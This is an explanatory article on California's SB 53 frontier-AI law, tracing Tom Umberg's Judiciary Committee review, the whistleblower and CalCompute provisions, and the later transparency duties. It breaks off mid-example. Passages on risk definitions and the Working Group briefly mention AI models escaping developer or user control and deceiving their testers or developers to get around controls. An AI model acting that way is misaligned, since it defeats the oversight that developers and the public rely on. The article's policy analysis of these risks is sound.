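# Tom Umberg and the California Senate's consideration of SB 53 in 2025

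## The bill, the senator and the steps a California bill must pass

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a California law on frontier AI models, the largest and most powerful AI systems. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September. People outside Sacramento know it mainly for its transparency duties. Large developers must publish a framework for managing their models' risks, and the state must run a channel for reports of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). The bill contained none of these duties when the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 8 April 2025. The committee's chair, Tom Umberg, voted in favour.

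The committee considered an earlier, smaller version of SB 53. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and set up a body to plan a public computing cluster. The Assembly, the Legislature's other chamber, added the transparency duties starting in July, so Umberg's April vote is evidence only of his position on the smaller bill.

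### The chair and the author

Umberg is a Democrat who has represented the 34th Senate district since December 2018 and keeps a district office in Santa Ana, according to BillTrack50's *Tom Umberg*. He was already chair of the California Senate Judiciary Committee in the 2021–22 session, according to the committee's *Welcome to the Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*.

Much of a chair's power comes from controlling the timetable. Under the California Legislature's *Standing Rules of the Senate* (2024), the chair sets the hearing for each bill, arranges the calendar, presides, and directs the order in which witnesses argue for and against. The chair also decides whether an author's amendments are "major or substantial", in which case the committee must have them two legislative days before the hearing. Supporters need 21 votes, a majority of the 40 senators, to withdraw a bill from a committee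 without the committee's consent. But the chair has no extra vote, and a bill leaves committee only with a majority of the whole membership, which on Judiciary meant seven of 13. The President pro Tempore, who leads the Senate, appoints the chairs.

Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 53 and also sat on Umberg's committee; the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Consent Calendar* (2025) for 8 April lists him as a member. The rules require a chair to let someone else preside when the committee takes up the chair's own bill. This did not apply to Wiener, who was not the chair, and he voted on SB 53 along with the other twelve members. Judiciary has since lost some of its jurisdiction in this field to a new Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection, which receives AI bills from 1 February 2026, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses'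 *SR 74* (2026).

### What survived of SB 1047

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. His first, SB 1047 in 2024, would have required developers of powerful AI models, and the companies supplying the computing power to train them, to put safeguards in place against critical harms, with a new state body to oversee the work. Newsom vetoed it that September. In the passages of his veto message that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, he objected mostly that the bill selected models by size and cost, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" while holding back innovation. In a March 2025 hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2025), Wiener said there were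 several aspects of SB 1047 "that the Governor did not criticize". He had put two of them into SB 53: protection for whistleblowers, and CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster.

### The route

A senator introduces a bill by sending it to the Senate Desk, where staff number and print it. The Committee on Rules, five senators led by the President pro Tempore, then chooses which committee will hear it. The Rules Committee uses a list of subjects in the Senate rules as a guide but does not have to follow it. If a bill spans two fields, the Rules Committee can order a double referral, which sends the bill to two policy committees in turn, either of which can amend or reject it.

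A policy committee reviews a bill's substance and can pass it as it stands, pass it with amendments, or decline to pass it. Passage takes a majority of all members, so a senator's absence has the same effect as a no vote. Uncontested bills may go on the consent calendar, a list of bills that a committee or chamber approves together without separate debate. Under the California Legislature's rules, a bill cannot go on that list if Senate amendments have changed its subject.

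Bills that cost money go on to the Appropriations Committee. Under the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure*, a bill with a fiscal effect of $50,000 or more in any one year goes to the suspense file, where it waits until the committee decides on all such bills together. *Frequently Asked Questions about Appropriations Committees' Actions* (Micheli, 2024) lists the usual outcomes as passage, passage with amendments, and being held in committee. In a newer variant of the last outcome, the committee labels the held bill a "2-year bill". CalMatters (2025) described committee chairs killing expensive proposals quickly and with little explanation, and more aggressively when the budget is tight, as it was in May 2025. Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, said that this was no year for "new offices, new agencies, new departments". SB 53, with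 its new consortium inside a state agency, was the sort of bill she had in mind, though she was speaking about the Assembly's list.

A bill that passes its committees goes to the Senate floor, where SB 53 needed 21 votes. Senators can still amend the bill there, but if they rewrite it, it returns to the Rules Committee. Once the Senate passes the bill, the Assembly repeats the same steps of policy committees, Appropriations and a floor vote, and typically amends it again, as the California Budget & Policy Center explains.

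If the second chamber amends a bill, the chamber where it began must vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. If the Senate rejects the Assembly's changes, three senators and three Assembly members can meet as a conference committee and draft a version for both chambers to vote on, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*.

The concurrence vote was the Senate's only vote on SB 53's transparency duties. As a safeguard, if the Senate's floor analysts find that the Assembly has rewritten a Senate bill, the bill goes first to the Rules Committee, which can hold it, send it to a policy committee, or recommend that the full Senate take it up. Rewriting is defined broadly and includes adding a new but related subject, or changing policy or cost enough that a committee might want to review the bill. A bill could come before the Judiciary Committee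 a second time in this way.

The governor acts last and can sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law unsigned. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto within 60 days.

### From one sentence to a full bill

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 as a single sentence declaring the Legislature's intent to pass a law that would "establish safeguards" for the development of frontier models and build the state's capacity to use AI. This version would not have required anyone to do anything differently. It left room for the findings of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert group that Newsom had convened after his veto.

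On 27 February Wiener replaced the sentence with a full bill, whose text is in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025). He used author's amendments, a procedure in which the chair of the committee holding a bill forwards the author's new text to the Senate without a committee meeting. The bill was still with the Rules Committee, so no policy committee had yet considered it.

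The half of the bill on whistleblowers applied to very few companies. It defined a "developer" as a person or company that had trained at least one foundation model using computing power worth $100 million or more at market prices. A foundation model, in this version, was an AI model trained on broad data, partly by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels), and usable in a wide range of contexts. A developer could not stop employees from disclosing certain information to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or a colleague with the authority to investigate, or retaliate against them for doing so. This protection applied if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a critical risk or that the developer had made false or misleading statements about how it managed critical risk.

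"Critical risk" set a high bar. It meant a foreseeable and material risk that a foundation model would kill or seriously injure over 100 people, or do damage worth more than $1 billion, by one of four routes:

- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack;
- conduct by the model itself, with limited human intervention, that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
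- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

An engineer worried about a biased hiring tool, for example, would have had to look elsewhere in the law for protection. For risks that qualified, the developer also had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

The bill's definition of "employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on managing risk, so the bill protected them too. Wiener's drafters seem to have copied this definition from SB 1047. It refers to "critical harm from covered models", using two terms from the older bill that the new bill does not define.

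The other half of the bill covered only the planning of CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud platform. It would have created a consortium of 14 people within the Government Operations Agency, which also houses the state's technology department. The agency's secretary would choose eight members and the leaders of the two chambers three each, from universities, national laboratories, labour organisations, public-interest groups and technical experts. The consortium would design a framework for the platform, preferably at the University of California, with staff to run it and help people use it. The agency would send the consortium's report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. The report had to estimate the cost of building and maintaining the platform, suggest funding sources, and propose how to decide who could use it. The CalCompute section would take effect only if the Legislature set aside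 money for it in a budget or another bill.

The Rules Committee ordered the double referral on 12 March, sending SB 53 to Governmental Organization and then to Judiciary, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a log of the bill's progress. The first choice follows from the California Legislature's list of subjects, which assigns Governmental Organization the bills on how the state government is organised. Judiciary's list covers courts, civil procedure, privacy and consumer protection. The whistleblower provisions were to go into the Labor Code, but the bill most likely went to Judiciary rather than the Senate's labour committee because those provisions relied on the courts for enforcement. They let employees seek injunctions, allowed successful plaintiffs to recover attorney's fees, and shifted the burden of proof to the developer once an employee had shown that whistleblowing contributed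 to the retaliation.

The Senate Governmental Organization Committee heard the bill on 25 March. Its chair, Steve Padilla, opened the hearing without a quorum, so Wiener presented to the senators who had arrived. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at once and called two witnesses. The first, Teri Olle, directed Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors (in California, the outside groups that promote a bill). She argued for CalCompute by pointing to the concentration of computing power, telling the senators that Stanford had 300 of the specialised chips that AI needs and Microsoft had 1.8 million. The second, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, spoke for the bill's whistleblower protections. He argued that the people working on an AI system will be the first to see it cross a dangerous threshold,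 and that without legal protection their warnings might reach the authorities too late.

Padilla asked for opponents and nobody came forward. According to CalMatters's record of the exchange, no senator asked Wiener a question. The committee reached a quorum only during the next item, and later passed SB 53 by 13 votes to none. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists two more members, Dahle and Smallwood-Cuevas, with no vote recorded. The hearing and unanimous vote suggest that the bill had no organised opposition yet, but they are weaker evidence of how closely the senators had read it.

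The amendments were printed on 27 March. The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff's description of the new version includes two provisions that were not in the February text. Members of the CalCompute consortium would be unpaid, though the state would reimburse their expenses, and the consortium would dissolve after submitting its report. These changes made the consortium cheaper and shorter-lived, which probably helped the bill's prospects in the Appropriations Committee. The Governmental Organization Committee left the substance of Wiener's February whistleblower provisions unchanged, and Umberg's committee would be the first to examine them in detail.

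## The Judiciary Committee's review in April 2025

The Judiciary Committee approved SB 53 on 8 April 2025 without debate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2025) for that afternoon lists 24 bills and marks SB 53, item 17, as one of eight on the consent calendar. Umberg read out the eight at the start of the hearing, before a quorum was present. He introduced SB 53 only as "Number 17, SB53, by Senator Wiener", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025).

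The vote came later, between a bill on jury selection and one on immigration officers at schools. Senator John Laird moved the consent calendar, and the first roll call produced nine ayes and no noes, two more ayes than the bills needed. Umberg kept the vote open for absent members, then handed the gavel to the vice-chair, Roger Niello, because he was needed at another committee. The final count was 13 to 0. Since the committee has 13 members, all of them voted aye, including Umberg, Wiener and the two Republicans, Niello and Suzette Valladares.

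LegiScan records the motion as "do pass", with a recommendation that the Appropriations Committee put SB 53 on its own consent calendar. The recommendation was not binding, because Appropriations has a separate rule for bills that cost money.

### How to read a consent vote

The California Senate Judiciary Committee voted on all eight bills on that day's list in a single roll call. The list included bills on HIV test results, stablecoins, juvenile case files and commercial fishing. Committee members had written five of the eight, including Umberg's bill on court fee waivers for veterans. A senator who voted aye was content to let the whole list through, but may not have read SB 53 and might have voted differently on a stronger version. Still, a senator with a serious objection to SB 53 would normally have asked for it to be taken off the list and given a hearing, and it stayed on the list.

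The vote is slightly better evidence of Umberg's views than of the other members', because he arranges the committee's calendar as chair. He at least accepted that the bill could pass without debate. He probably saw no legal problem that needed discussion, though he may simply have relied on his staff.

Bills outside the consent calendar got much more attention. Each side could call two main witnesses for two minutes each, other supporters and opponents then queued to give their names and positions, and the senators asked questions. SB 243, on companion chatbots, had a full hearing, at which a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot testified for the bill. Staff suggested changes in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) and noted opposition from industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights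 organisation. SB 420, on automated systems that make decisions about people, also had a full hearing, at which Umberg read into the record the amendments its author had promised to make later.

Later in the same hearing, Wiener presented SB 222, which would have let victims of climate disasters sue oil companies. According to the CalMatters transcript, Umberg praised Wiener's work but said he would not support the bill, which he thought "doesn't strike the right balance". He objected on legal grounds that a company responsible for 1% of the harm might have to pay for all of it, and that the bill reached back a hundred years. Since Umberg was willing to oppose Wiener in public, and SB 53 also dealt with proof and causation in court, his aye on SB 53 was probably more than a courtesy to its author. However, he gave no such explanation for that vote, and his remarks on SB 222 don't show which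 parts of SB 53 he liked.

### The staff analysis

The argued case for the bill comes from the committee's staff, in a 12-page analysis. Umberg's name is at the top, but it is also at the top of their analysis of SB 243. Both carry the initials "CK", most likely those of Christian Kurpiewski, the committee's deputy chief counsel. The analysis is good evidence of what Umberg and his colleagues had in front of them, but much weaker evidence of what they thought.

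Committee staff reviewed the 27 March text and called its definition of a developer narrow because of the $100 million threshold for computing power. The bill valued that power at market prices, so a company that owned its chips could not stay below the threshold by counting only electricity. Once a company counted as a developer, the bill covered critical risks from any foundation model it developed, stored or deployed, including cheaper ones. The definition of critical risk had not changed since February, with the same thresholds for harm and the same four routes to it.

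Staff did not describe the bill's odd definition of "employee", which covered corporate officers as well as the contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on managing risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the bill from early March, defines a "contractor or subcontractor" as a firm, its responsible managing officer, and any managers whom the Labor Commissioner has found responsible for wilfully violating the chapter. Read literally, this protected the contracting firm and any of its managers found to have broken the whistleblower law, but left it unclear whether an ordinary engineer there was protected. The Governmental Organization Committee had not changed the substance of the whistleblower provisions, so the problem was probably still there on 8 April. It no longer mattered once the Assembly removed contractors from the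 protections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### Whom an employee could tell

The bill would have protected employees only if they reported to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or a colleague with the authority to act, which left out anyone who went to a journalist or another state agency.

SB 53 would also have let employees report critical risk to the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which was for reports of possible violations of law or of a company's duties to its shareholders, investors or employees. The Judiciary Committee's staff explain that existing law requires the office to refer calls to the appropriate authority and keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

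A developer's monthly updates on an anonymous internal disclosure had to cover how the investigation was going and what the developer had done in response. At least once a quarter, the developer also had to share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee had accused of wrongdoing. This meant a middle manager could not keep a complaint from the company's leaders.

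The bill set slightly different standards for using the anonymous channel and for protection from retaliation. An employee could use the channel on a good-faith belief that there was a critical risk, but the ban on retaliation applied only if the employee had reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly grounded worry would have had a right to use the channel and receive monthly updates, but the bill might not have protected them if the company identified and punished them.

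Developers also had to tell employees about these rights in one of two ways. They could keep a notice posted in every workplace, give new employees an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to remote employees. Or they could send every employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure that each one received and acknowledged it.

### How a case would have gone through court

If a developer dismissed an engineer soon after she warned the Attorney General about a model, the bill let her sue. While the case was pending, she could ask a superior court for a temporary injunction, such as an order giving her job back. She could file in any county where the alleged violation took place, or where the person she accused lived or did business. The court could act on her request after she had served notice on that person.

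The standard for this early order favoured her, because the court had to issue appropriate relief if there was reasonable cause to believe that a violation had occurred. In deciding whether a temporary order was just and proper, the court also had to consider the "chilling effect" on other employees, who might keep quiet after seeing what happened to her. The order would last until a court or agency decided the matter, or until a date the court set. It would not stop the developer from disciplining or dismissing her for conduct unrelated to her claim of retaliation.

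At trial, the engineer would go first. She would have to show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her warning was a contributing factor in her dismissal. It would not have to be the main reason. An email in which her manager complained about the warning might be enough.

The burden then moved to the developer, which had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Umberg explained this term to the committee that afternoon while presenting his jury bill, calling it "a higher standard than preponderance". If the evidence about the developer's motives was evenly balanced, or even leaned slightly the developer's way, the engineer would win. The arrangement makes sense because the employer holds most of the evidence about why it dismissed someone. It was also familiar to California's courts,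 because section 1102.6 of the Labor Code already set the same two-stage test for ordinary whistleblower cases in almost the same words.

If a whistleblower won in court, the judge could grant an injunction and award her reasonable attorney's fees. The whistleblower provisions set no fine for the developer. Their strongest feature was probably that the developer would have had to obey an injunction while appealing it. Under section 916 of the Code of Civil Procedure, an appeal generally suspends enforcement of the challenged order, but SB 53 made an exception for its injunctions. Without that exception, a company with a large legal budget could have delayed an order through years of appeals, leaving it of little use to the employee.

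### The argument for the bill, tested against existing law

The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff's main argument for these provisions was that the government needs information from insiders. Foundation models are complex, they wrote, and most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate them alone. Companies under pressure to grow may also ignore dangers that only their employees can see. Staff wrote that, with no comprehensive regulation of the industry, whistleblowers are often "the last line of defense", and called protection for them an "essential safety valve".

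This argument is plausible, but staff offered little evidence for it. They named no AI employee who had suffered retaliation and no danger that had stayed hidden because someone feared speaking up. Besides the veto message, they cited only one outside source, a 2024 Washington Post article. They used it to support CalCompute, comparing the 350,000 specialised chips Meta wanted to buy with the 68 available to Stanford's language-processing group. Their argument was also broader than the bill. They wrote about harmful and unethical practices in healthcare, finance, employment and education, most of which would fall far short of the bill's thresholds of 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

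The bill's three sponsors made a sharper legal argument in a letter that staff quoted at length. They wrote that in established industries a safety hazard usually breaks some law, so existing law protects the employee who reports it. But they called AI "a nearly unregulated industry", where dangerous behaviour might be legal.

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids employers to block or punish disclosures to certain recipients, but the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of the law. An engineer's tests might show that a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, and her employer might release it anyway. If no law required the company to run the tests or hold the model back, her report would reveal a danger but no violation, and section 1102.5 would not protect her. The April version of SB 53 imposed no safety duties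 on developers, so its drafters needed to base protection on danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* similarly describes the enacted law as extending existing protections from legal violations to catastrophic risks.

The gap in existing law was smaller where a developer had made false statements. A company that misleads its customers or investors about safety may already be breaking consumer-protection or securities law, and section 1102.5 would then cover an employee who reported it. SB 53 would have helped mainly where it was unclear which law, if any, the statement broke.

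Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the enacted law for requiring whistleblowers to have more than a good-faith concern and to show that a risk was foreseeable and material, which it calls a departure from standard whistleblower law. The words "foreseeable and material" were already in the April text. The objection to requiring more than good faith seems too strong for California, where section 1102.5 also requires reasonable cause. The objection to the "foreseeable and material" requirement is harder to answer. An employee who reports a crime can point to a statute, whereas one who reported a critical risk had to make a reasonable forecast of mass casualties or enormous damage, perhaps from an unreleased model.

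### Sponsors, supporters and the missing opposition

The sponsors were Economic Security California Action, whose director had testified in March, and two groups that campaign on AI policy, Encode and the Secure AI Project. They began their letter by saying that AI companies often have employees sign non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements so broad that they prohibit nearly everything the law does not expressly protect. An engineer bound by such an agreement might not dare to report a safety concern to the government.

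The April text did not fully deal with this complaint. It prohibited any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stopped an employee from disclosing information, the same phrase as in section 1102.5, but did not mention contracts. A court might well have treated a company's standard agreement as a policy. Staff did not raise this question in April, but the drafters later resolved it. The enacted version also names contracts, according to the bill's digest, which CalMatters reproduces.

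The sponsors argued that the internal channel would bring dangers to a company's attention without government involvement. They added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes, so the bill would "codify what is an emerging industry norm". This made the requirement seem like a small burden. A company can drop or weaken a voluntary process whenever it likes, so the bill would mainly have added a legal obligation to provide the anonymity, the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to directors.

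Staff listed 13 supporters besides the sponsors. Several were AI safety organisations, including Redwood Research, Apart Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Others included Oakland Privacy, Indivisible CA: StateStrong and Porn Free Colorado. No major AI developer was on the list. Staff wrote "None received" under "Opposition", but their summary said that no *timely* opposition had arrived, so a letter may have come in late.

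TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association all sent people to the 8 April hearing to speak against other AI bills, but they said nothing about SB 53. Most likely they could accept a bill on whistleblowers and a computing study, or at least had more urgent bills to fight. Their silence made SB 53 an easy candidate for the consent calendar. By September, when the bill had grown much larger, all three groups had adopted an "oppose-unless-amended" position, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

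Staff quoted two paragraphs of Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047, including his complaint that the bill focused on the most expensive models. They did not ask whether the complaint also applied to SB 53, which again covered companies based on their training spending. It did in one respect, because an employee at a smaller developer could see the same danger and have no protection under SB 53. But Newsom was worried about safety standards that gave the public false confidence, and SB 53 at this stage set no standards for models.

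The analysis does not mention the Working Group that Newsom had convened after the veto, although the group had published a draft report on 18 March, three weeks before the hearing. Staff therefore gave the senators a summary of the governor's objections to the previous bill, but not of what his own experts were recommending instead.

Staff proposed no amendments to SB 53, and the committee made none. SB 97, on stablecoins, was the only bill on the consent calendar with amendments. SB 53 then went to the Appropriations Committee as worded on 27 March.

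## From the Senate's May vote to the Assembly's rewriting

The Senate Appropriations Committee sent SB 53 to its suspense file on 21 April, although Judiciary had recommended the consent calendar. The committee's $50,000 cost threshold all but required this. The Government Operations Agency later estimated that the CalCompute consortium alone would cost $2.5 million, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses. On 23 May the committee passed the bill with amendments by six votes to none, with no vote recorded for Dahle. Two of the six, Caballero and Wahab, had already voted for it in Umberg's committee.

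The text reproduced by CalMatters shows that the fiscal committee's amendments strengthened the whistleblower half of the bill and left the CalCompute plan alone, although such amendments often cut costs. Developers could no longer use contracts to stop employees from disclosing critical risk. They also could not silence outside firms hired to assess or manage that risk, or those firms' staff. The amendments replaced the confusing definition of a contractor with a plain list of independent contractors, freelancers and workers supplied by a labour contractor, if they worked on critical risk. Employees could now use the anonymous channel to report false statements as well as dangers. These changes probably came from Wiener and the sponsors, since they directly addressed the sponsors' complaint about non-disclosure agreements.

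The full Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May. Umberg voted aye, as did all ten Republicans. Three Democrats, Cervantes, Limón and Reyes, had no vote recorded. Umberg's vote is better evidence of his position than the April consent vote, because senators were voting on SB 53 alone. But since the vote was unanimous, it doesn't show whether he liked the bill more than his colleagues did. The text also still contained no transparency duties.

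### What the Working Group recommended

The Working Group published its final report on 17 June 2025, three months after the draft of 18 March. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. The report endorsed no particular bill. Staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later quoted its recommendations alongside SB 53's provisions.

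On transparency, the group wanted developers to disclose the risks of their models, what they had done about them, and how they had justified their decisions. It pointed to the tobacco industry, which had known that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. AI companies similarly know more about their own models than anyone else does. The group also wanted oversight of models used inside a company, since a sufficiently capable system might learn to deceive the people testing it.

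It suggested requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily, which would produce the most evidence. It raised the same concern as the sponsors, that a dangerous decision, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy, might be legal. It suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of whistleblower reports. It also stressed independent evaluation.

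The group was more cautious about which companies a law should cover. It thought the amount of computation used in training might work best as a first filter to pick out developers for closer scrutiny. It warned against thresholds based on company size, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model. It also said lawmakers should be able to update or replace whatever measure they chose.

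### The July amendments

The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved SB 53 on 1 July by 12 votes to none. Like Umberg's committee, it voted on a bill about whistleblowers and a computing study. On 8 July, Wiener added the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA) through author's amendments.

The new part applied to any company that had trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This replaced the old threshold of $100 million in computing costs. Such a company had to publish a "safety and security protocol" describing "in specific detail" how it tested for catastrophic risk, reduced it, protected its models from theft and would respond to an emergency. With each new model it had to publish a transparency report containing the results of its risk assessments. It also had to publish its assessments of risks from models it used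 internally, and report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. Members of the public could report incidents too. The bill provided for a civil penalty but left the amount blank.

Wiener had therefore adopted the group's main recommendations on transparency and its two-part system for incident reports. He also let employees report violations of the TFAIA, which partly provided the broader whistleblower protection the group had suggested. To keep the bill up to date, he let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" from 2027. He did less about outside assessment. A developer had to disclose whether and how it used third parties, and how much access it gave them, but it did not have to use any.

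Industry groups objected within days. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and criticised the $100 million computing threshold, although Wiener had just removed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies responded to the new text in a letter that CalMatters reproduces. They argued that the bill should target dangerous models instead of large developers, and quoted the Working Group's doubts about computing thresholds. They also argued that publishing detailed security practices would help attackers. They wanted a reporting deadline that left time to investigate incidents, and at least 60 days for developers to correct a violation before a penalty.

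The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee heard the bill on 16 July. It passed by nine votes to none according to the official history, although the committee's September analysis gives ten. The committee's amendments, printed the next day, made the bill stricter in several ways. In their analysis for the July hearing, staff gave these reasons for some of them:

- **Audits.** From 2030 developers would need a yearly audit by an independent outsider, to carry out the Working Group's recommendation on third-party assessment. The delay gave the young industry of AI auditors time to grow.
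- **Revenue.** A company would count as a large developer only if it also had annual revenue above $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups.
- **Urgent incidents.** If an incident presented an imminent threat, the developer had to alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours.
- **Shutdown.** Developers had to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. They did not have to keep that ability, as SB 1047 would have required.

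The auditor would check whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance. The developer would have to give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed, and the Attorney General would get a summary within 30 days of the audit. No other part of the bill would have required an outsider to check a company's account of its safety work.

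The July amendments also lowered the threshold for catastrophic risk from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, and set the penalties that the bill had left blank. The lowest was $10,000, for an unknowing violation that put nobody in serious danger, and a company had 30 days to correct its first such violation. A company that knowingly created a material risk of death could pay up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $10 million for later ones.

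The revenue test moved the bill further from the Working Group's advice, because the group had warned about this kind of company-level threshold. The test spared startups, but it also exempted any small company with a dangerous model from most of the bill.

### The changes in September

The Assembly Appropriations Committee put SB 53 on its own suspense file on 20 August and passed it with amendments on 29 August, 11 to 1. Assemblymember Tangipa cast the first vote against the bill. The amended text, printed on 2 September, no longer contained the audits, which had been in the bill for less than seven weeks. An Assembly floor analysis of that text puts the revenue threshold at $500 million.

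Three days later, on 5 September, the Assembly rewrote much of the bill on the floor. The safety and security protocol became a "frontier AI framework", with simpler disclosure requirements. Incident reports would go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, rather than the Attorney General. The Attorney General also lost the power to redefine which companies the bill covered. The Department of Technology would instead send the Legislature recommended changes each year.

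Several other changes reduced what the state or the public would learn. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, but would send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. In July, any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, had counted as a critical safety incident, but now it counted only if it led to death or injury. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's staff pointed out that this excluded third-party auditors and red-teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave.

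Staff wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and listed the removal of the audits among the changes. They gave no other reason for removing them. The passages they quoted from industry letters do not mention audits, so it is unclear who asked for the removal.

According to the Assembly's floor analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association welcomed the concessions but kept their "oppose unless amended" position. They still thought a company's size was a poor guide to danger, a view the Working Group shared. Their complaint that a company might not know all the facts by the 15-day deadline was weaker, because the September text let it file an amended report later. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error", though that was the maximum and the penalty had to depend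 on the severity of the violation. However, the September text had dropped the 30-day period for correcting a first minor violation, so on this point the industry was worse off than in July.

The three groups also argued that California should not rewrite its whistleblower law for one industry, since existing law protected workers who reported illegal conduct or unsafe workplaces. This argument did not address the Working Group's point that a dangerous decision might be legal.

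In the same analysis, Wiener did not address these objections individually. He described the bill's requirements and said that California could show "that safety does not stifle success". The sponsors had responded more directly to the complaint about costs in an earlier letter, calling the duties minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar argument in support of the bill. It already published a safety policy and reports on its models, as did several competitors, and it argued that without a law, companies might cut back on these programmes to compete. The argument is reasonable, though a company that already met most of the requirements had less to lose from the bill than one that did not.

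Because the bill had changed so much, it went back to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which passed it on 11 September by 12 votes to one. The full Assembly passed it the next day by 59 votes to seven.

### What the final version requires

The enacted law defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun to. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

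Only large frontier developers have to publish a frontier AI framework. It must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models and handles incidents, among other subjects. The law requires the company to follow its own framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. It does not set a level of safety that models must meet. Requiring a company to follow its framework makes its promises enforceable, but also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

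Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For a smaller developer, the report covers basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Either can put this information in a model card, the document companies commonly publish with a new model. Companies can redact trade secrets and security information but must generally explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

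A critical safety incident can be harm from a catastrophic risk, or death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A frontier developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

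The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section does not mention them, so the TFAIA sets no fine if they fail to report.

The whistleblower half changed as well. The main differences from the version that Umberg's committee approved are these:

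| | April 2025 text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Trained a foundation model with computing power worth at least $100 million | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50, from a single incident |
| People protected | All employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
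| Protected subjects | Critical risk, or false statements about managing it | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the TFAIA |
| Contracts that silence employees | Not mentioned | Prohibited for covered employees |
| Anonymous internal channel | Every covered developer | Large frontier developers only |
| Publication and incident reports | None | Required |

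### One engineer under both texts

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company builds the software that customers use to reach its models. She has no responsibility for managing risk. She finds strong evidence that one model could give expert help to someone releasing a chemical weapon, in an attack that would kill about 70 people, seriously injure no one else, and cause well under $1 billion in damage. She tells the Attorney General, and the company fires her.

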